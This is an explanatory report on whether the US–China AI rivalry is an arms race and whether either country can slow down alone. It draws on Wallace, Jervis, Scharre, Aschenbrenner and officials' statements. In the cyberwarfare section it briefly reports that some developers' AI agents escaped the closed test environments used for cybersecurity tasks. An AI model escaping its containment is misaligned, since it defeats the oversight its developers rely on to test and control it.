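# The US–China AI arms race: how far it drives investment, and whether either side can step back alone

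## What an arms race is, and what stepping back would mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of military and economic power. Politicians and lobbyists in Washington often call the competition an "AI race" or an "AI arms race", and conclude that neither country can risk slowing down while the other keeps going. Some critics reply that the leader has room to slow down, others that there is no race, and others that talk of a race creates the danger people are warning about. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but people also talk past each other because they mean quite different things by "arms race" and "slowing down".

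### Arms races and security dilemmas

Political scientists use "arms race" in a fairly strict sense. When Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) whether the term fits AI, he took his test from Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). On Wallace's definition, two or more states are in an arms race when:

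- each shapes its foreign and defence policy heavily around the other;
- their capabilities are roughly comparable, which rules out a great power and a small neighbour;
- the military spending of both grows abnormally fast at the same time;
- the growth comes from the rivalry and not from causes at home.

Wallace put numbers on "abnormally fast". Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. At 4.5 percent a year, a budget doubles in about sixteen years, at 10 percent in a little over seven, and at 25 percent in about three. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, though Scharre notes that definitions commonly require unusually rapid growth.

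Causes are harder to check than growth rates. A government may raise its defence budget because arms makers have friends in parliament, or because some region needs the jobs, and on Wallace's definition that is no arms race even if a rival happens to be doing the same. With AI the difficulty is worse, since most of the money is private and the people who put it up want customers, whatever they think about China. (Scharre's own verdict in 2021 was that military AI spending came nowhere near the threshold.)

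Wallace studied whether arms races make war more likely. He fitted a smooth curve to each major power's arms spending, used it to estimate how fast each party to a dispute had been arming beforehand, and multiplied the two rates. The product is high mainly when both sides are arming quickly. In a hypothetical example, two states whose spending grows at 12 percent score 144, while a pair growing at 20 percent and 1 percent scores only 20, about the same as two states arming at the ordinary rate. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

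These startling figures help explain why the phrase "arms race" frightens people, but they are contested. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) reports that critics attacked both the index and Wallace's choice of disputes. States that expect a war also tend to arm for it, so the arming could be a result of the approaching war rather than its cause. Wallace himself was firm only about the weaker claim that arms races give early warning of escalation.

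The security dilemma is a looser and wider idea. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) started from the fact that no authority can enforce agreements between states. Each state has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat. When states respond to each other's defences with countermeasures, both sides can end up poorer and no safer.

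An arms race in this sense requires no minimum level of spending, and its steps need not involve weapons. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author reckoned that if both countries built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. But if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so Britain should build. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

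A chip embargo or a data centre can work the same way as that railway even if military budgets barely change, and Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI much more accurately than "arms race" does. A security dilemma assumes that both sides would settle for safety, so two states bent on conquest could have a textbook arms race without one. Outsiders can rarely tell which situation they are looking at because, as Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, fear and ambition produce the same hostile acts. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own demanding idea of safety prevents that bargain. Reassurance can ease a dilemma that rests on mistrust, but it does little for a deep one.

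### The technology, and who pays for it

These ideas developed around battleships and missiles. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and such technologies spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Ding and Dafoe (*Engines of Power*, 2021) give three characteristics of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving, it has many uses across many industries, and much of its benefit arrives only after people have redesigned other things around it. Factory owners gained very little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor. Ding and Dafoe add that armed forces usually depend on civilian industry to develop such technologies, which makes military AI hard to separate from civilian AI.

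Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves as the technology advances, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training.

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run these models. In practice, this means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Developers have doubled their training compute about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A laboratory can use its compute to serve customers, build the next model or do safety research, but compute used for one is not available for the others.

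In each country, the government, the military and the companies have interests that only partly overlap. Governments write the rules, control exports, fund research and buy the products. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army decide what their forces use. The models come mostly from private laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China, while cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own many of the data centres. Companies do most of the spending. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records pledges of $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone. So a proposal that "America" or "China" step back usually means that a government should require or persuade its companies to do so.

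### How the race language spread

Between 2015 and 2025, talk of an AI race shifted from preventing one in weapons to winning one in the technology as a whole. An early use of the phrase came in July 2015 in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), in which AI and robotics researchers asked whether humanity would start "a global AI arms race" or prevent one. They called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Two years later China's State Council issued a national AI plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) that called AI "a new focus of international competition". It aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with goals in areas including industry, medicine and national defence. In late 2019 Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, told a debate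 audience that the United States might be losing "the AI arms race to China", a remark that Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (2019) disputed. American policy changed in September 2022, when the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, told a technology summit in his *Remarks* (2022) that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in CNAS, *The Illusion of Controls*, 2023). On 7 October the Commerce Department followed with export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls* (2022) presented as limits on China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, only four months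 after OpenAI released its first model of that type. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", whose opening lines put the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026).

### Four ways to step back

Unilateral restraint means holding back without a prior agreement that the rival will do the same. A state could hold back by fielding military AI more slowly, training frontier models more slowly, releasing them later, or spending less, and it could do any one of these without the other three.

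If the Pentagon refused to field any AI system that had not completed a full programme of tests, American laboratories could still train models at the same pace, release them on the same dates and spend just as much. Something like this already happens without anyone choosing it because, as Scharre observed, militaries lag the private sector in adopting information technology.

Advocates of what they call "pacing" usually aim to slow training so that capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Slower training need not save money. A laboratory that moved a third of its chips from building its next model to safety research and serving customers would pay the same for hardware and power. It could still release its finished models on schedule and sell them to anyone, including the armed forces. However, AI models can now do AI research, so a laboratory that cut its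 training runs and used its existing models as researchers might slow down less than it appeared to.

Washington or Beijing could instead delay releases, for example by ordering laboratories to wait six months between finishing a model and offering it to the public. Laboratories would keep working on the successor in the meantime, could use the finished model internally, and might give it to the military from the first day. This form of restraint could even slow a rival, because competitors can learn from a release. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked and was worth copying.

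Falling spending is poor evidence of restraint. If a government withdrew its subsidies for data centres, total spending would fall, but its laboratories could keep up their pace of training and release for some time by getting more out of each chip, and its army could still field whatever it had planned. Chinese laboratories are already under pressure to economise on compute in this way. Spending can also fall because investors lose enthusiasm, without anyone choosing to hold back.

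The four carry different risks for a country that steps back first. An army that fields its systems late may be weaker in a war next year. The danger from slower training is further off and harder to estimate, while later release mostly costs a company revenue. A rival would also notice a public release at once, but might not notice a training run inside a private data centre. Political debate tends to blur these distinctions. When Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, says that speed wins, he is talking about fielding weapons and military software. Vice President Vance's warning about a pause concerns AI development in general, so a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

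Even people who keep these meanings apart disagree about whether one side can step back alone. They part on five questions:

- Does the rivalry drive the spending, or would the companies spend about as much for the sake of their customers? If they would, a government that renounced the race would change rather little.
- Would a lead in AI decide a war, or would it be one advantage among many, which a nuclear-armed opponent could survive?
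- Does the logic of racing punish whoever holds back first? Jervis thought that states with a margin of safety could afford to wait and see what a rival did, so the answer may depend on how much a country stands to lose if its rival exploits the pause.
- How many months of its lead would the United States give up by slowing down, if China advances partly by learning from American models?
- When states have shown restraint on their own in the past, did their rivals answer in kind, take advantage, or ignore it?

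## Scharre's account of AI as the military frontier

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre argues that AI will shift power between countries much as the industrial revolution did. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and later, as TIME recounts, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He wants the United States to compete hard in AI and denies that there is an AI arms race, yet he thinks military competition in AI could leave both the US and China worse off.

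### A new industrial revolution

Scharre starts with the nineteenth century. When the industrial revolution began, Russia was Europe's leading economic power because of its size. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent, and by the turn of the century both had overtaken it. The change was more brutal outside Europe. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, China had about a third of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and India about a quarter. By 1900 China's share had fallen to 6 percent and India's to less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

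The Industrial Revolution also made coal and steel measures of national power, and countries were willing to fight wars over oil. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk based on his book, Scharre asked what "the new oil" is and answered with four battlegrounds: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions.

This claim is about national power in general, not only war. In 2021 Scharre wrote that the larger long-run advantages may come from civilian uses of AI, because productivity gains compound. In the book, he also warns of a "creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" if democracies fail to lead in AI (quoted in Siddarth, 2023, *Reimagining Democracy’s Defense*).

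Others often make Scharre's argument sound narrower or fiercer than it is. CNAS's page for his book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a "struggle to control artificial intelligence" and emphasizes the armed forces. Siddarth counts Scharre among those who want America to step up an arms race with China, though she notes that he avoids the term. *Book review*, a critical online review, suggests that he is mostly trying to talk the United States into a war with China. That seems unfair, since his talk opposed a complete break with China in AI research and he has proposed rules to keep naval and air incidents from escalating. The phrase "main battleground", which Scharre quotes, comes from Xi Jinping, who used it in 2021 to describe science and technology as a whole.

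### Data, chips, talent and institutions

Scharre lists four sources of advantage in AI: the data that systems learn from, the specialised hardware they run on, the people who build them, and the institutions that put them to use. He leaves out algorithms because researchers publish them so freely that nobody keeps an advantage for long.

Scharre doubts the common view that China is ahead on data. China has about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, but footage of faces is no use for training a computer to fly a fighter jet. A country's population matters less than the number of users its companies have, and Facebook and YouTube have more than two billion each, against 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. Beijing also limits what private companies may do with personal data, because the Communist Party does not want anyone else to have its surveillance powers. Companies can also generate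 some of the data they lack. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, added 20 billion simulated miles to the 10 million or so that its cars had driven on real roads without a driver.

Scharre thinks hardware gets less attention than it deserves. He says training compute doubles every six months, while better algorithms double what developers get out of the same compute every eight or nine months. Over six years, the first trend multiplies compute by about 4,000, and the second multiplies the result by another 350 or so. This is roughly how he arrives at a millionfold increase in effective compute by 2030, if both trends last. Very few countries can supply advanced chips, which Scharre compares to enriched uranium. Taiwan and South Korea make the most advanced ones, using equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so these five can shut a rival out if they act together.

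China produces more of the world's top AI scientists than any other country, but many of them leave. About 90 percent of Chinese graduates who take an AI doctorate in the United States stay there afterwards. Scharre wants the United States to make immigration easier for them while policing espionage more strictly.

*Book review* objects that these four things are simply resources, and that "battlegrounds" is an odd name for them. The name does fit chips, because Washington can use export controls to deny them to China, and China can try to get round the controls or build its own supply chain. It also fits talent, because a researcher who settles in California is not working in Beijing. But it does not fit the other two. An American company loses nothing when a Chinese company collects more data at home, and the Pentagon gets no worse at buying software when the People's Liberation Army (PLA)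 gets better at it. This matters a little, because one of those two is the item Scharre cares about most.

### Why institutions matter most

Scharre thinks whoever finds the best ways of using AI will win, even if somebody else has better technology. The CNAS page calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four and Siddarth calls them the most important, but the idea is Scharre's own. In October 2025 he told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the same was true of most revolutions in military tactics. Armies that had tanks and aircraft still had to work out how to use them.

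Scharre's favourite success story is Heron Systems, a little-known company that entered a contest for AI pilots in simulated dogfights, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Heron's program beat Lockheed Martin's in the final and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot fifteen to nil. Heron got its training data from a league of 100 AI agents that fought each other in simulation until the winning one had flown the equivalent of more than thirty years. DARPA had taken an interest in the firm because of a program that played the computer game *Doom*, which one of Heron's programmers had built on a day set aside for pet projects. Scharre gives much of the credit to institutions, both the company that let its staff experiment and the agency that let an unknown firm compete.

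Most of the Pentagon does not work like that. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960 and pays for 3 percent today. It therefore has to bring in technology from private companies, but its purchasing system is suited to technology that moves from the military to companies. Professional identity also hinders adoption. Air Force drone crews wear flight suits and sit in a mock cockpit on the ground, because the service prizes its pilots. The Army cares much less about pilots and calls its drone crews operators. It adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier than the Air Force, although the two services flew very similar aircraft from the same manufacturer.

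In the 2025 interview, Scharre described the military rivalry as a competition in adopting AI, which bears on whether either side can step back alone. He put the US military five years behind the frontier in adoption, "charitably", and perhaps ten. Even if American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, a military that far behind gains almost nothing from their lead.

If he is right, American laboratories could lose several months of their lead without making the armed forces noticeably weaker. Scharre does not draw that conclusion, and it holds only while armies are slow to adopt AI. It is weaker for cyberwarfare. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view that adoption will probably be fastest there because AI already operates on computer networks. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to enriched uranium, since denying a rival the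 best chips matters less if the quality of the best model hardly affects the outcome. Both could hold if a country needs chips to run AI throughout its economy and armed forces as well as to train the leading model, but the case for export controls would then depend more on the quantity of chips than on the lead in models.

*Book review* disagrees on this point. It argues that research on the most capable general systems matters more than deploying the AI that existed in 2022, and that advances in the basic technology will matter most beyond about five years. On this view, Scharre underrates how fast AI is improving. Who is right depends on how much a model improves in a year compared with how much an army gains by learning to use last year's model well. If models improve enough each year, an army that is slow to adopt AI could still overtake a faster adopter by using a newer model.

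### From better awareness to "hyperwar"

In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt that the website Big Think published in February 2023, Scharre writes that AI gives armed forces awareness of what is happening, precision, coordination and speed. He expects these to make the battlefield faster, more transparent and more lethal.

Software that can sift huge amounts of sensor data makes it hard for troops to hide, so they rely more on camouflage, decoys and deception. A side that can find a target can hit it quickly and accurately, and the side that shoots a split second earlier is more likely to survive. This gives commanders a reason to let machines react for them. Better coordination lets units spread out and still attack together.

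Armies may suffer heavy losses before they learn to fight under such conditions. In Napoleon's time, defenders fired on average about two shots at each soldier who crossed open ground towards them. By 1916 they could fire about 200. Generals kept sending men forward, and Britain lost 19,000 on the first day of the Somme. The armies did not adapt their tactics until early 1918.

The largest change Scharre foresees is swarming, in which many units move independently but adjust to one another. People can do this only in small groups. Sports teams rarely field more than a dozen players, and military squads have about seven to fourteen members. Armies organize larger forces into a hierarchy in which each commander directs perhaps three to five subordinate units. AI systems do not have this limit and could coordinate thousands of drones that scatter under fire and then converge from several directions.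 Scharre says most drone attacks so far have used masses of drones that do not respond to each other, which is not swarming in this sense.

If large swarms worked, other armies might have to copy them. Commanders would then set goals and supervise while machines ran the fighting, and might gradually hand over more decisions. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College has described a possible "singularity" at which the human brain can no longer keep up with the battle and has to leave most decisions to machines. Allen and Hussein (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, call a similar condition "hyperwar", conflict so automated that hardly any time remains between decision and action. They conclude that America must reorganise to adopt safer and more explainable AI and keep its advantage. Scharre puts more stress on the danger that political leaders might still choose whether to start such a war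 but lose the ability to limit or end it.

Scharre calls warfare by large swarms "likely decades away, if at all", and in 2025 he still expected the wider shift to take several decades. However fast decisions become, someone still has to build the drones, move them to the front and maintain them. He also does not expect bloodless wars between robots, because he thinks people will still have to suffer before governments agree to stop.

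Decades may be too long an estimate for cyberwarfare. In the same interview, Scharre said that AI models were not yet good enough at software engineering to work as malware that adapts by itself, though he was sure they would improve. His CNAS colleague Ben Hayum reports that in summer 2026 four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledged that some of their agents had escaped the closed environments in which they were being tested on cybersecurity tasks. The gap in software engineering skill that Scharre described is closing quickly, though escaping a test environment is still far from fighting a war.

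### A security dilemma without the spending

Scharre has denied that there is an AI arms race in his 2021 paper, in the book (as even *Book review* acknowledges) and in interviews since. This is easy to miss because he also writes in the book of a "race" to lead in AI and write the rules of the century. That race is about technology and influence across the whole economy. He denies an arms race in Wallace's sense, which requires abnormal growth in military budgets.

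His main evidence is a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon's 2020 budget included about $5 billion for AI research and development, or 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Wallace's test concerns growth rather than share, but this share is too small for AI to have produced the growth the test requires. Spending on AI would have had to jump from $5 billion to about $75 billion in one year to raise the whole budget by 10 percent. Scharre gives no figure for China, but he does not strictly need one, because an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides.

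In the 2025 interview he put the share at about 1 percent and remarked that this was not even a priority. He said the budget shows that senior officials' first priority is really the Joint Strike Fighter, even if they say it is AI. He again credited Bloomberg and dated its work to a couple of years earlier, so the figure cannot show what the Pentagon spends now. The estimate is also rough, because AI may be a component of a hundred programmes rather than one budget item like a ship. Scharre admits this, and says that the Pentagon has no good figure of its own.

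That leaves a security dilemma, which in Scharre's version does not depend on how much either side spends. He follows the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack. But when the rival responds, both sides can end up facing a worse kind of war, even if neither spends much. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much from the weapons.

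Scharre thinks competition in AI could lead to a loss of human control as each side speeds up to match the other. He is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", using the term in the looser sense that biologists apply to predators and prey, which both get faster as they adapt to each other but end up no safer.

### Why armies find it hard to hold back

In 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors chose to "go to Terminators" while American machines still only helped people to decide. He imagined that the Terminators would decide faster, even if they decided badly. In a fight that depends on speed, an army could lose because it kept a careful human check on its weapons. This pressure to automate might lead it to drop the check, even though it would prefer both sides to keep theirs.

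Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode, because a crew may have no time to respond to several incoming missiles at once. Scharre worries that this small area of machine control will grow. But speed is useful only if the decisions are good enough, and commanders have their own reasons to want weapons they can trust. Scharre often tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five incoming American nuclear missiles in 1983. Petrov knew that the warning system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. A faster, automated system might have had no way to detect that its sensors were wrong.

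The argument also depends on what each side believes about the other. People in Washington have told Scharre that China will automate more readily because an authoritarian government does not trust its soldiers. He is not convinced, because the current and former Chinese officers he has met were wary of AI and wanted people to keep supervising it. He worries more that the PLA will cut corners on testing, either because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered a system into service. But Work's question still matters even if the Chinese officers are sincere, since American planners cannot inspect Chinese weapons and have to guess.

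Militaries may also field systems before they have finished testing them. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one hazard, the vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said afterwards that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

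The V-22's deadline came from the Pentagon's own budget, not from competition with a foreign rival, so the case shows that militaries take such risks even without a race. Scharre infers that a race would make them take more, which is plausible, but the V-22 case cannot prove it. The case does suggest that ending the rivalry would not by itself make military AI safe. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent such risks either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

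Scharre's third obstacle is that no one can force both sides to stop. Share-trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, and they have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge or leap before anyone can react. Regulators introduced circuit breakers in response, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. Every trader has to obey, so no firm loses out to a competitor that keeps trading. Countries at war have no such regulator, so if two automated forces began to escalate against each other in a "flash war", they would stop only if the governments themselves had arranged a way to halt them.

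### What Scharre would do

A country can adopt most of his remedies alone. In 2021 his first recommendation to American defence leaders was better testing, because a 2019 RAND study had found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe. He also argues that armies should design their equipment, training and doctrine so that people keep control of combat. A country that visibly spends money on safety gives its rivals some evidence that it means what it says, and officials can avoid feeding the rivalry by not announcing an AI arms race. In the later interview he added human circuit breakers, which are limits within a country's own weapons that require a person to approve any further action once things go wrong. Such a limit can contain an accident, but it cannot replace a regulator, because the enemy's weapons may not have one.

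Helping the rival sometimes makes sense as well. Scharre says the United States gave competitors its permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. It did so because a stolen Soviet bomb or a rogue Soviet commander would have threatened Americans too. He thinks governments could look for AI safety methods to share for the same reason, while keeping to themselves whatever makes a weapon more powerful.

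Other measures need agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement to keep their ships and aircraft from dangerous encounters, and Scharre suggests a similar agreement for autonomous vessels and drones. He says the rules would be meant to prevent accidents during a peacetime crisis, anticipating the objection that they would collapse in wartime. He considers a general ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power supports one, but he is more hopeful about narrow limits, such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control or banning autonomous weapons that target people.

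*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) helps to explain why a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might succeed where a broader ban would not. Countries weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and they need clear limits that they can keep and others can check. Scharre thinks armies need autonomous weapons less for killing individual soldiers than for destroying radars when the enemy is jamming communications. The moral objection to targeting people is also stronger, because a soldier can escape from a tank that is being targeted but has no such escape from a weapon that targets people. He concedes that the war in Ukraine has weakened his point about military need, since both sides there jam drones that hunt individual soldiers. Such a ban would also be hard to check, because much of the difference between a permitted drone and a prohibited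 one may be in the software.

Siddarth complains that the book calls on democracies to advance a "positive agenda" but offers too little on governance. She wanted more on the power of a few AI companies, lost jobs and how citizens get a say. She also doubts that avoiding the phrase "arms race" changes rivals' behaviour much. Her criticism applies less to his military proposals, which are fairly specific, than to the rest of his programme.

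Scharre denies that these dangers oblige the United States to give up military AI, just as the dangers of nuclear weapons do not oblige it to disarm alone. But he does support delaying a weapon until it has passed its tests, which is a form of one-sided restraint. Such a delay is less of a disadvantage than it seems, because an unreliable weapon endangers the army that fields it. The people who died in the V-22, for example, were Americans. Restraint is harder in the race for speed, because a country that insists on a human decision where its enemy does not may react too late. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare was an appealing idea, but that he did not know how anyone would impose one.

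## Why both governments say they cannot slow down alone

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that asked the AI industry to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Two days later President Trump called the campaign for tighter limits on AI a "sick conspiracy" that served only China, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Trump and the Global Times were each defending a longer argument about why their own country should not be the one to slow down.

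### Washington's argument

People who say the United States cannot slow down alone usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.
2. The advantage compounds, so even a short lead can grow into a decisive one.
3. China will keep going whatever the United States does.
4. If China promised to slow down, nobody could check that it had.
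5. So an American slowdown would hand China the lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument most fully in 2024. He expected AI to reach "superintelligence", when billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human ones, could work on new technology day and night. He compared the military result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had barely as many troops and tanks, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to the coalition's technology, which was twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

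Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China does, so the analogy holds only if superintelligence could also overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thought a country with superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones, and build enough interceptors to stop any missiles that were left. These are guesses about future inventions, and the argument depends heavily on them, because it is hard to dictate terms to a country that can still destroy your cities.

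The advantage would compound because AI systems would do AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that once models could build their successors, AI might go from about as capable as people to far more capable in a few months.

He argued that China could compete because it can make adequate chips, had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and could steal the rest from poorly guarded American laboratories. He allowed that the Communist Party might smother AI with regulation, but he would not count on it. The argument also requires that China will not stop. This is a planning assumption, and it may well be sensible, but he did not show that it was true.

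He doubted that treaties would work because he expected cheating to bring quick gains. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would keep thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would gain either side very little. A country that secretly restarted AI development might gain a decisive advantage within months, so inspectors would have to catch it almost at once.

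Aschenbrenner thought the United States might have to slow down, for example by taking an extra six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were safe. It would have time for that with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. He therefore advised securing the lead first, above all by guarding the laboratories better, and using part of it for safety later. The usual conclusion, that the United States should never slow down, is stronger than his and follows only if the delay would be longer than the country's lead.

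### What American officials say

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. In a November interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that the interviewer asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead. He replied that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, but he did not want regulations that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Later that month, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist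 regulation of AI’* (2026).

He seems willing to accept American rules that barely reduce the country's lead, but unwilling to accept any international ones. His fear of a distant second place doesn't fit well with his claim in September that the United States was "leading, by a lot, every other country", because a country that far ahead could adopt some guardrails that slowed it down a fair amount and still stay first.

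Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in the same month that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article that cites Reuters, reports his remarks. A moratorium is a complete stop, but Amodei had proposed slower progress, so someone could agree with Johnson about a moratorium and still support Amodei's proposal.

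Vice President Vance has been less certain. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he did not know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. By September 2026 he was also suspicious of AI companies' requests for regulation, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", though he also wanted the government to regulate "smartly".

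Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats the US lead in AI as a source of bargaining power. In May 2026 he called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, the United States would lose some influence over the rules, as well as some of its technological advantage, by slowing down. His reasoning can also support a negotiated slowdown, since bargaining power is useful only to a government that eventually intends to bargain.

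None of this shows that racing is safer than slowing down. That would be true only if falling behind were more dangerous than building AI too fast, a premise the usual argument leaves out. Defense Secretary Hegseth stated it openly in a January 2026 memo on military AI, which told the Pentagon to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend). But he was writing about military adoption, where Scharre's story of the V-22 suggests the opposite.

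China is probably not the only reason for Washington's reluctance to slow down. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes officials who were wary of undercutting the American lead and a president who was reluctant to hinder hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Some people in the administration wanted stronger safety measures. Officials who oppose regulation for commercial reasons can also cite China, so readers cannot tell from their speeches how much the rivalry matters to them.

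### Which premises can be tested

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong as stated. He told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that "you can do anything in China", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. Since August 2023, China has required Chinese companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment. It has also published several frameworks on AI risks, including lost jobs and misuse in weapons, although Gizmodo's *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi* describes the frameworks as optional.

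Trump could fairly reply that China's binding rules deal mostly with what AI services tell the public and do not limit how fast a company trains its next model. But then they are poor evidence for his other fear, that regulation puts a country in second place. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. Regulation clearly did not cripple them, though the order of events does not prove that it helped them.

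Whether China would keep going if the United States slowed down is harder to test. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense, says Beijing "is already racing to build and acquire these AI capabilities" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), referring to systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. His remark is evidence of what China does while the United States is racing too. The only evidence of how China would respond to a US slowdown is indirect, from how China and other rivals have responded to restraint in the past.

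The evidence so far suggests that the gap between the two countries is not widening, which counts against the claim that advantages compound. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and a JPMorgan analysis that placed several Chinese models released that summer close to the American frontier. The Global Times has an obvious interest in this story, but the figures come from American institutions. Aschenbrenner could answer that compounding starts in earnest only when AI does most of the research, and that China keeps up partly by copying. Even if either answer is right, a short lead does not yet grow by itself.

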